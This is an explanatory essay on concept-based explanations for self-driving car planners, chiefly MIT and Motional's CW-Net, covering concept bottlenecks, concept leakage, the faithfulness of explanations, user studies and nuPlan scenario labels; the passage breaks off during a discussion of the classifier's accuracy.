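# Concept-based explanations for self-driving planners: what they justify and how well people understand them

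## How a self-driving car picks a path, and what a concept-based explanation is

A self-driving car's planner is the software that repeatedly decides where the car should be during the next few seconds and how fast it should get there. Many planners assemble a set of candidate trajectories, which are possible future paths with timing. A learned model, the scorer, gives each candidate a score, and the car follows the one with the highest score. These planners can imitate human driving closely, but people can't tell from a score why the car braked.

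Concept-based explanations are meant to fill that gap by linking the choice of path to concepts, which are properties of a scene or a path that people can name, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to cyclist" or "comfortable". One example is CW-Net, which researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional first described in a preprint in November 2024 and then in *Nature* in September 2026. The value of such an explanation depends partly on how the named concepts were involved in the computation that picked the path, and partly on how people interpret the explanation.

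### From sensors to steering

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), the first CW-Net preprint, describes the driving software as a chain of three modules. Perception turns sensor data into a symbolic description of which objects are nearby and where they are. The planner takes that description and outputs a trajectory. The controller works the steering, throttle and brakes so that the car follows that trajectory. An explanation of the planner covers only the second module, so if perception misses a pedestrian, an accurate account of the planner's decision will leave the pedestrian out too.

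Older planners consisted largely of rules that engineers wrote and people could read. Hu (2025), in *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning*, explains why Motional is moving away from them. In the older design, each module passes on only the information that engineers selected, small perception errors grow on the way to the planner, and rules start to conflict as more are added. The learned replacement has a scene encoder, a trajectory generator and a ranker. It is less readable than the older design, and concept-based explanations are one attempt to recover the lost readability.

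Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, give the general form of a scoring planner:

τ* = argmax s(τ, o), over all τ in T

Here T is the set of candidates, o is the sensor data, s is the scorer and τ* is the trajectory the car drives. Some planners take T from a fixed library of trajectories, usually built by clustering recorded human driving, and others generate new candidates for each scene. SparseDriveV2 has a fixed library of about 262,000 candidates, made by combining 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles. With either kind of planner, the scorer picks a trajectory even if T contains no good one, and the fault then lies with the generator.

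### DriveIRL: a score learned from human drivers

CW-Net sits on top of a modified version of DriveIRL, a Motional planner. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the original on the Las Vegas Strip.

1. The planner receives the car's own speed, acceleration and steering, the type, outline and speed of other road users, a detailed map, the route, and about one second of history.
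2. A hand-written generator produces candidates, usually 50 to 150 of them, by applying different accelerations along the route. These range from a hard brake (−5.0 m/s²) to a moderate speeding up (1.5 m/s²).
3. A safety filter discards dangerous candidates. It asks what would happen if the car followed the candidate for one second and then braked firmly, while every other vehicle braked hard. If the gap to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 metres, the candidate goes.
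4. A neural network scores the candidates that remain.
5. The controller follows the one with the highest score.

Only the scoring step is learned, using inverse reinforcement learning. This method takes observed behaviour and looks for a reward (a rule that assigns numbers to behaviour) that would account for it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the behaviour that scores highest. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A model can learn how typical drivers trade safety against speed from recordings of earlier merges, so nobody has to specify that trade-off by hand.

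In DriveIRL the recordings are 182,032 driving scenarios from Las Vegas, about 556 hours in all. The network gives each candidate τ a reward r(τ), and a standard formula turns the rewards into probabilities:

P(τ) = exp r(τ) / Σ exp r(τ′), where the sum runs over all candidates τ′

Training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the candidate closest to what the human driver did. An extra weighting gives more influence to scenes where that probability is still low. On the Strip, the car with its safety filter drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only in zones where the test rules required it.

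Under this formula, adding ten to every candidate's reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with the others in the same scene. The comparison measures likeness to an expert's driving. A winning score means roughly "this is the most like what the expert would have done here", but it doesn't show whether the expert would have slowed for the van, the junction or the speed limit. We also can't assume that training has recovered the drivers' own priorities. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) repeats a warning by Arora and Doshi that finding the reward which best explains behaviour is "essentially ill-posed", because many different rewards fit the same driving.

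The original DriveIRL is partly interpretable because its scorer starts from six named features: time to collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the largest jerk (change in acceleration), the largest sideways acceleration, continuity with the car's recent motion, and closeness to the speed limit. Each feature gets its own score, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores, so an engineer could see which feature contributed most. But the network mixes information from the features before it computes the scores, so the time-to-collision score may also reflect the speed limit or the jerk. Phan-Minh and colleagues tested a variant that kept the features separate, and it hit the vehicle in front in 1.8% of simulated scenarios, compared with 0.1% for the full design.

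The modified version that CW-Net builds on has no such list. A larger network condenses the scene and a candidate path into a series of unnamed numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into a reward. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states that ordinary networks entangle concepts so much that tracing one concept's influence on the output becomes intractable.

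### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concept scores through which a model must pass to reach its decision. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to the concepts and f maps the concepts to the decision. In their knee x-ray example, g detects ten signs, such as bone spurs, and f grades the arthritis from those signs alone. PyC Team's *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a programming tutorial, has a driving example in which g checks a picture of a junction for a green light and an ambulance, and f decides whether to cross. A network that went straight from pixels to the decision could be explained only by the colour of some pixel.

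Because f receives only the concepts, a person can change one and recompute the result, for example to check whether the car would still stop if the ambulance score were zero. Such explanations are therefore called causally faithful, meaning that the model computed its decision from the stated quantities. Koh and colleagues stress that the edit changes a value inside the model, not the world. The result describes the model and may not hold for real ambulances.

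Building a bottleneck model from scratch requires training data with a label for every concept, and the model can be less accurate than an ordinary network. In the x-ray task, the bottleneck models did about as well as an ordinary network or slightly better. The best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of pictures when identifying 200 bird species, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to add a bottleneck to a trained network. They freeze the network, collect examples with and without each concept, and find the direction in the network's internal representation that separates the two groups. A simple new predictor makes the decision from the input's position along these directions. With eight concepts, this nearly matched the original network at detecting malignant skin lesions. On a task with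 100 kinds of everyday image, accuracy fell from 70% to 52%. Adding a side path that carries the full internal representation around the concepts raised it to 68%, but a decision that uses the side path doesn't depend only on the concepts. CW-Net is also an addition to a trained network, and its main form has no side path.

The main weakness of this approach is that a concept score may not measure the concept it is named after, even when it was trained on labels for that concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports learned concepts that corresponded to nothing meaningful in the input. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with meaningless random projections, and accuracy stayed competitive. Enough random projections preserve the information in the original representation,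 and the later layer can learn to reconstruct it. This is an extreme case of concept leakage, where a score carries information beyond its named concept. Their proof of exact reconstruction needs at least as many scores as the representation has independent dimensions, so a planner with a handful of concepts probably leaves less room for leakage than an image classifier with hundreds. Still, a bottleneck planner's good driving is no evidence that its "close to cyclist" score responds to cyclists, so someone has to check that score against labelled scenes.

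Heat maps and rationales are two other common kinds of explanation. A heat map marks the parts of an image to which the network's output is most sensitive. It might highlight a van without showing whether the van counted as stopped, as close or as blocking the lane. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) review such visual methods in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* and call them informative but sometimes misleading, since the picture may hold only for particular data or modelling conditions. A rationale is a sentence in ordinary language that a system produces after the action to make sense of it. It can be correct, but unless the system's design ties it to the quantities behind the action, it may just be what a person would plausibly have said in that situation.

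### Did it cause the choice, is it true, and was the choice right?

Suppose a car brakes and its display reads "approaching stopped vehicle". This one message raises three questions, and their answers can differ.

An explanation is faithful if the stated reason produced the planner's choice. Evidence for faithfulness comes from the planner's design and from experiments that change a concept score and observe the effect on the decision.

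An explanation can faithfully reflect the planner's decision and still give a reason that is false about the road. On a closed course, Kenny and colleagues' test car braked as its stopped-vehicle score rose, although no vehicle was there. They report that the explanation was faithful even though the reason was false. The reverse also happens when a rationale mentions a cyclist who is there but played no part in the planner's decision. To check whether stated reasons are true, researchers compare concept scores with labelled scenes and report precision (the share of a detector's alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it catches).

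An explanation can correctly state why a planner made a choice without showing that the choice was right. For example, a planner may stop because the vehicle ahead is standing still, even though that vehicle is parked and there is ample room to pass. Whether stopping was right depends on the alternatives and on a standard outside the model, such as traffic law or a safety margin. A scoring planner chooses by comparing paths, so a list of concepts for the winning path does not establish that the runner-up was worse. The reward does not establish whether the choice was right either, because it measures resemblance to human driving, and human drivers make mistakes.

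### Understanding the car, trusting it and liking the explanation

An explanation is meant to change what a person understands or feels about a system. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define a mental model as a user's understanding of the AI system. For a car, that is a person's working idea of how it behaves and why, which they use to predict what it will do. Explanation satisfaction is the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) treats trust as an attitude towards the system. Someone can be pleased with an explanation and trust the car but still be wrong about what it will do at the next junction.

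The most direct test of a mental model is a prediction task, in which people see a situation and say what the system will do. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking people how confident they are and why they chose their answer. Researchers can instead have people draw a diagram of the system or find errors planted in a description of it. Hoffman and colleagues advise using more than one method, because the results do not always agree. They cite a study in which operators could control a simulated industrial plant well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of how it worked.

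Tambwekar and Gombolay measured both prediction and preference in a study of 231 people and a simulated car on a highway. Participants watched short clips and predicted the car's next moves. They then predicted again while viewing a description of the car's decision rule, presented as a decision tree, program-like code, or one of two texts. All four versions contained the same information. People rated the simplified text more useful than the tree, but they predicted the car's moves better with the tree than with either text. Trust did not differ detectably. Participants with little computer-science experience benefited relatively more from the simplified text, so the ranking is not the same for everyone. This implies that researchers studying CW-Net and similar methods cannot use ratings of an explanation as a substitute for testing prediction.

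An explanation that helps people predict a system may still not help them perform better with it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) lists team performance as a level of evaluation separate from satisfaction and comprehension. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants who classified emails and birds. Concept bottlenecks improved people's decisions only under certain conditions, which included the task feeling difficult and the concepts being easy to identify.

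### Who the explanation is for

A safety driver, trained to supervise a test vehicle and take over when needed, has seconds to act and wants to know what the car will do next. The explanation has to be short and faithful, but it does not always have to be true, because the driver can see the road. For example, a display that shows a stopped vehicle in an empty lane warns the driver that the planner has gone wrong.

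An engineer has more time and wants to know which component failed. Kenny and colleagues suggest that concept scores could help test engineers give more precise feedback to the people who improve the model. A false reason helps the engineer find the fault if the planner actually relied on it, but an unfaithful reason, one the planner didn't use, sends the engineer to the wrong part of the system.

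Passengers usually cannot intervene. Kenny and colleagues expect explanations to help them most when the car departs from normal human driving, for example when it is very cautious or gets stuck. A pleasant but uninformative explanation is probably also most likely to satisfy passengers in these situations, because they have few chances to find out that it was wrong.

After a crash, an investigator has to establish what happened and whether it was acceptable. This requires a stored record of what the perception system detected, which candidate paths the planner had, how it scored them, and whether a backup system overrode it. Concept scores can be one part of that record. The investigator also needs a standard for judging the choice, which the planner does not contain.

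## CW-Net: scoring paths through named driving situations

CW-Net rebuilds the last step of an existing driving planner so that it scores every candidate trajectory through a few named concepts. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the planner computes its choice from the same concept scores that it displays. The choice does depend on those scores, but it is harder to establish that the concepts' names correctly describe the reasons for it, because most of the concepts describe the scene, which is the same whichever trajectory the planner chooses.

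### The architecture and its training

In the first preprint, the planner considers 146 candidates at a time. A hand-written generator supplies 143 of them. The other three come from the scene encoder, the neural network that condenses the car's surroundings into numbers. The unnamed numbers that the planner computes for candidate i are its embedding, z_i. With R for the original planner's reward layer, the choice is:

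i* = argmax R(z_i), over i = 1 to 146

CW-Net inserts a concept classifier C after the embedding. C turns each z_i into 8 to 10 scores between 0 and 1, one for each concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new reward layer R′ receives those scores and nothing else:

i* = argmax R′(C(z_i)), over i = 1 to 146

The classifier therefore runs once for every candidate trajectory, so a single moment of driving produces 146 scores for "approaching stopped vehicle". The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) describes the main design of the *Nature* version in the same way, with the concept layer feeding the final stage that scores trajectories.

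The researchers freeze the network that produces the embeddings and train only C and R′, using two losses (penalties that training tries to reduce). One is a concept loss, which compares C's scores with labels on recorded driving. The other is a choice loss, which grows when CW-Net prefers a different candidate from the one the original planner chose. A standard way to write such a loss, with k for the original planner's choice, is:

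L_choice = −log [ exp R′(C(z_k)) / Σ exp R′(C(z_j)) ], where the sum runs over all 146 candidates j

CW-Net learns to copy the original planner, whereas DriveIRL learned to copy human drivers. If the original planner tends to brake for no reason, training rewards CW-Net for braking there too. This suits an explanation, because a corrected copy would hide the faults an engineer is looking for. The original planner did have faults, and *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's account of the *Nature* paper, describes it as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps".

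Koh and colleagues distinguish three ways to train a concept bottleneck. In independent training, the decision layer learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the concept classifier is trained first, and the decision layer then learns from its outputs. In joint training, both learn together, and errors in the decision also change the concept scores. CW-Net's training is joint, since it applies its losses simultaneously. The drawback is that the choice loss can change what the "approaching stopped vehicle" score responds to, as long as the score still matches its labels well enough.

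### Its origin in prototype-wrapper networks

Two of CW-Net's authors had already wrapped an interpretable layer around a trained network in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023). That paper introduced the prototype-wrapper network, or PW-Net, which forces an agent to decide by comparing its present situation with prototypes, recorded examples that each stand for a kind of behaviour.

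Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, write the original agent as

π(s) = W f(s) + b

where s is the current state, f is an encoder that turns it into an embedding, and W and b belong to the last layer. PW-Net keeps f and replaces the last layer. It measures how similar the current embedding is to the embeddings of the prototypes, which people choose by hand. The notes that accompany the code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, give "right turn" and "brake" as examples. A second set of weights, also set by hand, connects each prototype to an action. The explanation then takes the form "the car braked because this moment resembles that one", and a person can look at the earlier moment. Kenny, Tucker and Shah found no loss of performance compared with black-box agents. In their user study, PW-Nets gave people better-calibrated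 trust and better task performance than standard interpretability methods did.

CW-Net keeps the frozen encoder and the replaced last layer, but uses concepts instead of examples. An example is concrete, but it doesn't show in which respect two moments are alike. A recorded braking scene may contain a stopped van, a junction and a wet road, and the viewer has to guess which of them mattered. A concept name removes that guess but requires labelled training data. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026) reports that the training set for the *Nature* version of CW-Net had 130 million labelled examples.

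The prototype work also found a conflict between making a layer readable and making it useful. The original PW-Net paper included a variant that learned its prototypes together with the task, and Vamshi and Yang describe its performance as noticeably weaker than that of the black-box agents. They instead choose the prototypes first, by finding a representative point for each kind of action and replacing it with the nearest real training example. They then fix these prototypes and train the rest of the network on the task. In preliminary tests on standard simulated control tasks, this matched PW-Nets with hand-picked prototypes. CW-Net uses joint training but maintained its driving performance, so if the conflict did any damage, it more likely affected the meaning of the concepts.

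### How closely CW-Net drives like the original

The first preprint compares CW-Net with the original planner on nuPlan, a public benchmark in which planners drive through recorded traffic scenes in simulation. Their driving performance differed by less than 1%. Tomov gives the same margin for the *Nature* paper but describes the comparison as being with top autonomous driving algorithms, a broader claim than matching the original planner.

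The preprint also reports ranker accuracy, which is how often CW-Net and the original planner chose the same path out of the 146. The values are 0.94 and 0.95. A random pick would match about 0.7% of the time, so the concept scores preserved nearly all of the information that the original planner used to rank paths.

These two results measure different things. Two planners can choose different paths and drive equally well, especially when one generator produces many candidates and neighbouring ones differ only slightly in acceleration. They can also agree on 95% of choices but differ on a few important ones, such as those in rare emergencies, which have little effect on a benchmark average. Neither result shows what happened in the scenes where the planners disagreed, which would be the ones to examine for a safety case.

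The concept scores describe exactly how the rebuilt planner, R′, chose a path. They describe the original planner closely but not exactly, because R′ picks a different path in about one choice out of twenty. MIT News reports that CW-Net leaves the original deep learning model unaltered. That is true of the frozen part, but the car with CW-Net on board follows R′.

### The parallel variant

The preprint also contains a parallel variant, in which the concept classifier draws on the same internal information about the scene and the paths, but its concepts do not affect which path the car chooses. Removing the classifier from this version would not change how the car drives.

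Such a design is easier to add to an existing vehicle, since a wrong concept score cannot change the driving. The concept scores also don't have to rank paths, so they are less likely to carry information that their names do not cover. The drawback is that the display may show a concept that had no effect on the planner's choice. For example, it may show "close to cyclist" because the embedding contains the cyclist, even though the reward layer ignores that part of the embedding.

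This matters when a planner drives correctly for the wrong reason. In the main design, a concept with no influence on R′ can still show as active, but an engineer can trace its contribution to the choice and find that it is zero. The parallel variant has no such contribution to trace, so the engineer would need further experiments on the embedding to find out whether the planner used any of what the display shows.

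### What causal faithfulness covers

Tomov makes the strongest claim: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". Eoin Kenny, the lead author, is more measured in MIT News, saying that causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations".

R′ takes only the concept scores C(z_i) as input, so two candidates with identical scores must get identical rewards.

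The guarantee covers only the planner, however, and a car can brake for other reasons. Tomov's article describes a stop near a cyclist that a backup safety system caused, after the planner had based its decision on something else. The concept display was useful there because no concept matched the braking. The guarantee would be accurate if worded as "If the planner chose to brake, it computed that choice from these scores."

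The formula compares candidates, so a concept can influence the choice only if changing its scores would change which candidate ranks first. The word "triggered" can therefore mislead even for the planner, because it suggests that one concept rose and the car braked as a result. A high score alone does not establish influence. Suppose "close to cyclist" is 0.95 for all 146 candidates and R′ is a weighted sum, as a single layer usually is. Then the concept adds the same amount to every reward and has no effect on the choice, although it is the brightest item on the display.

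For a weighted sum, this can be written out. With weight w_k for concept k, the advantage of path a over path b is

R′(a) − R′(b) = Σ w_k [c_k(a) − c_k(b)], where the sum runs over the concepts

Only the differences between the two paths' concept scores affect the choice. Adding 0.1 to a concept's score for every candidate path would change the display but not the driving. If R′ has a more complicated form, the overall level of the scores can matter too, because one concept may change how strongly another counts. In either case, explaining why the car chose path a over path b would require showing the two sets of scores side by side.

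### Ranking 146 paths with concepts about the scene

Most of CW-Net's concepts describe the scene, such as a stopped vehicle ahead, which is there whether the car brakes, coasts or accelerates. If each score reflected only the scene, C would give all 146 candidates the same scores, R′ would give them the same reward, and the planner would have no basis for choosing among them. Yet 8 to 10 scores reproduced the original planner's choice about 95% of the time.

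So at least some of the scores must differ from path to path. A concept that describes the path could legitimately account for some of this difference. For the scene concepts, any difference has to come from the embedding, which contains information about the path as well as the scene. What follows is an inference from the design, and Kenny and colleagues do not report it as a finding.

For example, candidate path A might brake gently while candidate path B keeps its speed in the same scene. The weights in R′, invented here, are 50 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 3 for "close to cyclist".

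| | Path A: brake | Path B: keep speed |
|---|---|---|
| "Approaching stopped vehicle" | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Its contribution (× 50) | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| "Close to cyclist" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Its contribution (× 3) | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Reward | 43.35 | 42.35 |

The car brakes, and the display reads "approaching stopped vehicle: 0.81". If the car had kept its speed, the display would have read 0.79, which a driver would interpret the same way. The concept decided the outcome, but only through the 0.02 difference between the two paths' scores, because the shared level of about 0.8 cancelled out. People can read a score of about 0.8 as meaning that there is probably a stopped vehicle ahead, but it is much less clear what the 0.02 difference means, because the vehicle is equally present for both paths.

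The gap could simply be the old, unnamed reward in disguise. Suppose the original planner gave path A a reward of +0.5 and path B a reward of −0.5, and C learned to output

c_i = 0.80 + 0.02 × R(z_i)

This gives exactly 0.81 and 0.79. Multiplying by 50 turns the scores into 40 + R(z_i). The 40 is common to all the scores, so it cancels, and R′ recovers the original ranking in full. The concept would still pass a test, because with a threshold of 0.5 both scores count as "yes", which is correct if a stopped vehicle is there.

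The small number of concepts gives less protection against leakage here than it might seem to. The proof by Schmalwasser and colleagues concerns rebuilding the whole representation, but a scoring planner has to preserve only one number per path, the reward, and a single leaky concept score can hold that number.

The meaning of a gap between two candidates' concept scores depends on how the training labels were assigned. A scenario label such as "approaching stopped vehicle" belongs to a moment in a recorded drive, and the recorded car took only one path through that moment. There are two simple ways to use such a label in training. If all 146 candidates inherit it, the concept loss pulls their scores towards the same value, and any gap between them is a departure from the label. If only the candidate nearest to the recorded path gets it, the other 145 scores have no training target and are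 extrapolations. Neither method provides labels that support scoring path A at 0.81 and path B at 0.79. Only the choice loss directly encourages such a gap, and it contains no concepts. If labels were computed separately for each candidate, the gap could be right or wrong about the path.

The problem would be obvious under independent training, the first of the three methods that Koh and colleagues distinguish. With scene labels copied to every candidate, R′ would receive 146 identical rows of zeros and ones and could not learn to rank the candidates.

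### The general argument about leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) note that leakage is a known weakness of concept bottlenecks in general, not just those used for driving. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces leakage to the standard training objective, which requires that a concept can be read off its score but not that the score be free of other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

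The paper defines this precisely using a quantity from information theory, I(Z; X | C), where X is the input, C is the true concept label and Z is the score. It measures how much the score reveals about the input beyond what the label already does, and it is zero for a clean concept. In the driving example, paths A and B have the same label, "stopped vehicle ahead", but their scores differ (0.81 and 0.79), so the quantity is above zero.

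*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* reports experiments that measure leakage on five image collections, with models that received labels for some properties but not others. On MPI3D, a set of pictures of a robot arm with an object, the models had to name the object's shape and had no labels for the arm's horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then trained a small classifier to recover the withheld properties from the concept scores, and measured how much this reduced the uncertainty about those properties that remained once the concept labels were known.

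The proposed remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, uses a small extra network to predict each score from its concept label alone, and training penalises the difference between that prediction and the actual score. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, so training moves the scores of all inputs with the same label towards the same value. A setting called γ controls the strength of the penalty. The table gives results for withheld properties that were relevant to the task, with γ at its highest for the minimal models.

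| Image collection | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, concept bottleneck | Leakage, minimal bottleneck | Task accuracy, concept bottleneck | Task accuracy, minimal bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered objects) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
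| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows are the closest to CW-Net's situation. The concepts had little to do with the answer, yet the ordinary bottleneck models were right almost every time. Accuracy collapsed once the penalty removed the extra information. All the models identified the concepts with 100% accuracy on these two collections, so measuring concept accuracy could not have distinguished a clean bottleneck from a leaky one. Accuracy also collapsed, to 24.2% and 29.7%, in two other designs, which restrict the information after the concept scores instead of inside them.

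The ordinary bottlenecks also kept information that was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, the scores reduced uncertainty about the object's orientation by 20.6%, although orientation had no bearing on the answer. Pressure from the task is therefore not the only source of leakage, so CW-Net's parallel variant would also have some leakage.

The results were less dramatic on real photographs. The penalty removed little of the leakage on CIFAR-10, and the paper says complete removal remains difficult on varied data. Accuracy fell by only a few points in the last three rows, where the concepts were more informative about the answer. Leakage contributes most to accuracy where the named concepts are least suited to the decision. Concepts that describe only the scene are badly suited to choosing between paths through it, so this finding counts against a generous reading of CW-Net's 95%.

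Leakage also weakens the usual test of a causal explanation, which is to change a concept and see whether the decision changes. On some of the image collections, correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck model increased its errors, because each correction also overwrote the extra information in the concept's score. Changing a concept in a planner would overwrite this information too. If an engineer sets "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for all 146 candidates and the car no longer brakes, the engineer cannot tell whether the common level of 0.8 or the gaps between paths had made it brake, because the change erased both.

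In CW-Net, if every candidate path inherits the scene's label, the penalty would push all 146 scores for a concept towards a single value, and the scene concepts could no longer rank the paths. The planner would then need concepts that properly depend on the path, such as the distance it leaves to the vehicle ahead. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* also suggests, as future work, adding an explicitly unnamed score to capture whatever the task needs that the concepts do not cover. In a planner, this would at least let a display show how much of a decision depended on named concepts.

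### The best reply for CW-Net

A defender of CW-Net can object that "approaching stopped vehicle" describes what the car does as well as the scene. A path that slows down behind a stationary van looks more like recorded cases of approaching a stopped vehicle than a path that passes the van at full speed. C would then be scoring how well each path fits a type of situation, and 0.81 against 0.79 would be a small but real difference in fit. The embedding combines path and scene, so the classifier has the information it needs to score that fit. The disguised-reward formula above shows only that leakage is possible, and C may not have learned anything like it.

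The level of a score may also be more informative than the weighted-sum formula suggests. Classifiers of this kind normally squeeze an unbounded internal number into the range from 0 to 1, and the squeezing is strongest at the ends. The internal difference that separates 0.79 from 0.81 would separate 0.020 from only about 0.023. When "approaching stopped vehicle" is near zero for every path, it therefore has little room to influence the ranking, and when it is around 0.8 it has about eight times as much. A driver who sees the concept light up learns that it has come into play. (The same arithmetic applies at the top of the range: around 0.98, a very confident score has about as little room as one at 0.02.)

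A defender of the concept scores can also point to the car's behaviour. In one test-track episode, the driver blamed a traffic cone for repeated stops, while the display indicated a stopped vehicle. The stops continued after the researchers removed the cone. It would be surprising for the display to explain the stops better than the driver did if the scores were just a disguised reward with arbitrary names.

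I think the reply justifies the concept names, but not reading meaning into small differences between scores. It makes it plausible that an active concept identifies a type of situation that the planner has registered, rightly or wrongly, and that affects its choice. It gives no reason to believe that the difference between 0.81 and 0.79 measures anything a person would call "approaching a stopped vehicle", because neither the labels nor the usual accuracy tests are fine enough to check this.

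Three experiments would narrow the question. Researchers could round every concept score to one decimal place and measure how often CW-Net still agrees with the original planner. If agreement stayed near 95%, the decision would rest on differences large enough for a person to see. If it fell sharply, the decision would depend on decimals that the display hides. Researchers could also replace each scene concept's 146 scores with their average, one concept at a time, which would preserve what the concept indicates about the scene and remove only its ability to tell paths apart. Finally, they could apply the leakage measurement from the image experiments to driving by training a small classifier to predict the original reward from the scores of candidates that share the same labels.

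### What the concepts justify

Justifying a choice means giving a reason why it was acceptable, and a concept score supplies only part of that reason. "Approaching stopped vehicle" names the kind of situation the planner responded to. This can rule out some explanations of a stop, such as the cone, and give an engineer a place to start looking. The Rundown notes that the paper's validation results contain classification errors, so the name does not establish what was on the road.

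The concept covers both good and bad responses to a situation. A path that stops five metres behind the van and one that stops half a metre behind it are both ways of approaching a stopped vehicle, whether the car brakes gently or hard. A path that swerves across a solid line to get round the van may also have begun in the same situation. A score for the situation does not show these differences. The 50 in the worked example would not show them either, because the choice loss trained R′ to match the original planner's preferences, whatever they were.

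Someone arguing that the car was right to stop behind the van would need to know the gap each path left, the braking it required and the rule that applied to the lane, for the rejected paths as well as the chosen one.

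## The labelled driving scenarios that concepts are learned from

CW-Net's concept classifier learned "approaching stopped vehicle" from recorded scenes already labelled for that concept. Such labels determine what each concept name on the display means, and researchers also use them to check whether the concept scores are right. In the first preprint, the scores did badly on that check. Kenny and colleagues attribute this to the planner, but their results do not rule out a fault in the labels or the classifier.

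### Two training sets and an unexplained total

The first preprint describes two labelled sets, one of 500,000 scenes with 8 labels and one of 3 million scenes with 10. The classifier scores candidate trajectories, so each scene is paired with about 141 paths, giving roughly 70 million scene-path pairs in the smaller set and 420 million in the larger. MIT News reports 130 million examples for the *Nature* version, which matches neither total, and does not explain what it counted as one example.

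The 141 pairs from one scene provide less information than 141 separate scenes would. If the scene has one cyclist, all 141 pairs contain that same cyclist. The extra pairs could help more with a label such as "slow", which may fit one candidate and not another.

Some labels are defined by fixed rules that don't fully match the everyday meaning of their names. "Close", for example, means that another vehicle is within 3 metres. Software can apply this rule consistently to millions of scenes, but what a driver would call close depends on the situation. A gap of 3 metres is normal in a queue but alarming at 50 km/h. If the distance is measured between the vehicles' bodywork, a car in the next lane will often count as close. A classifier could therefore learn the rule perfectly and still mislead someone who takes the word in its everyday sense.

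### How nuPlan turns recordings into scenario tags

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) explains how to tag driving scenarios without a person watching every scene. Its dataset is nuPlan, the benchmark that Kenny and colleagues used to compare CW-Net with the original planner. nuPlan holds 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with 73 scenario types. People drove the cars, because a planner that learns from automated driving may copy another system's faults.

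The tags come from a chain of software:

1. A perception system finds the objects in the laser scans and links them into tracks, with a position, heading, size and speed for each vehicle. It works on stored recordings, so it can use later moments to correct earlier ones.
2. A second program infers the traffic lights from how road users move. Vehicles crossing a junction in a given direction imply a green light, and vehicles slowing or standing in the approach lane imply a red one.
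3. Rules search the tracks and light states for scenario types, using simple attributes such as speed and changes of state.

The traffic-light step could complicate explanations. If the evidence for a red light is that other cars stopped, it is hard to tell from the data whether a planner stops for the light or because the cars ahead stopped. A queue behind a broken-down van may also be mistaken for a red light.

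Labels made with hindsight can also contain information that the planner did not have at the time. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested how much their cleaner tracks matter by adding errors typical of a car's onboard perception system. One learned planner's score in simulation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.64. A label with a sharp threshold is probably more sensitive to such errors, since an error of 20 centimetres can move a vehicle across the 3-metre line.

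nuPlan leaves out night driving and heavy rain, because its perception system would have been less reliable in them. A classifier trained on its tags would therefore see no cyclists in the dark. Location matters too. A planner trained only on Las Vegas scored 0.91 there for predicting the human driver's path, 0.57 in Boston and 0.28 in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. A concept classifier that reads such a planner's embeddings would probably lose accuracy in a new city as well.

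### How well the classifier learned its concepts

Kenny and colleagues tested the classifier on recordings that they had kept out of training. In the first preprint, accuracy averages 0.54 across concepts, precision 0.23 and recall 0.77. F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), is high only when both are high. It averages 0.31 and ranges from 0.82 for "slow" to 0.00 for "bike".

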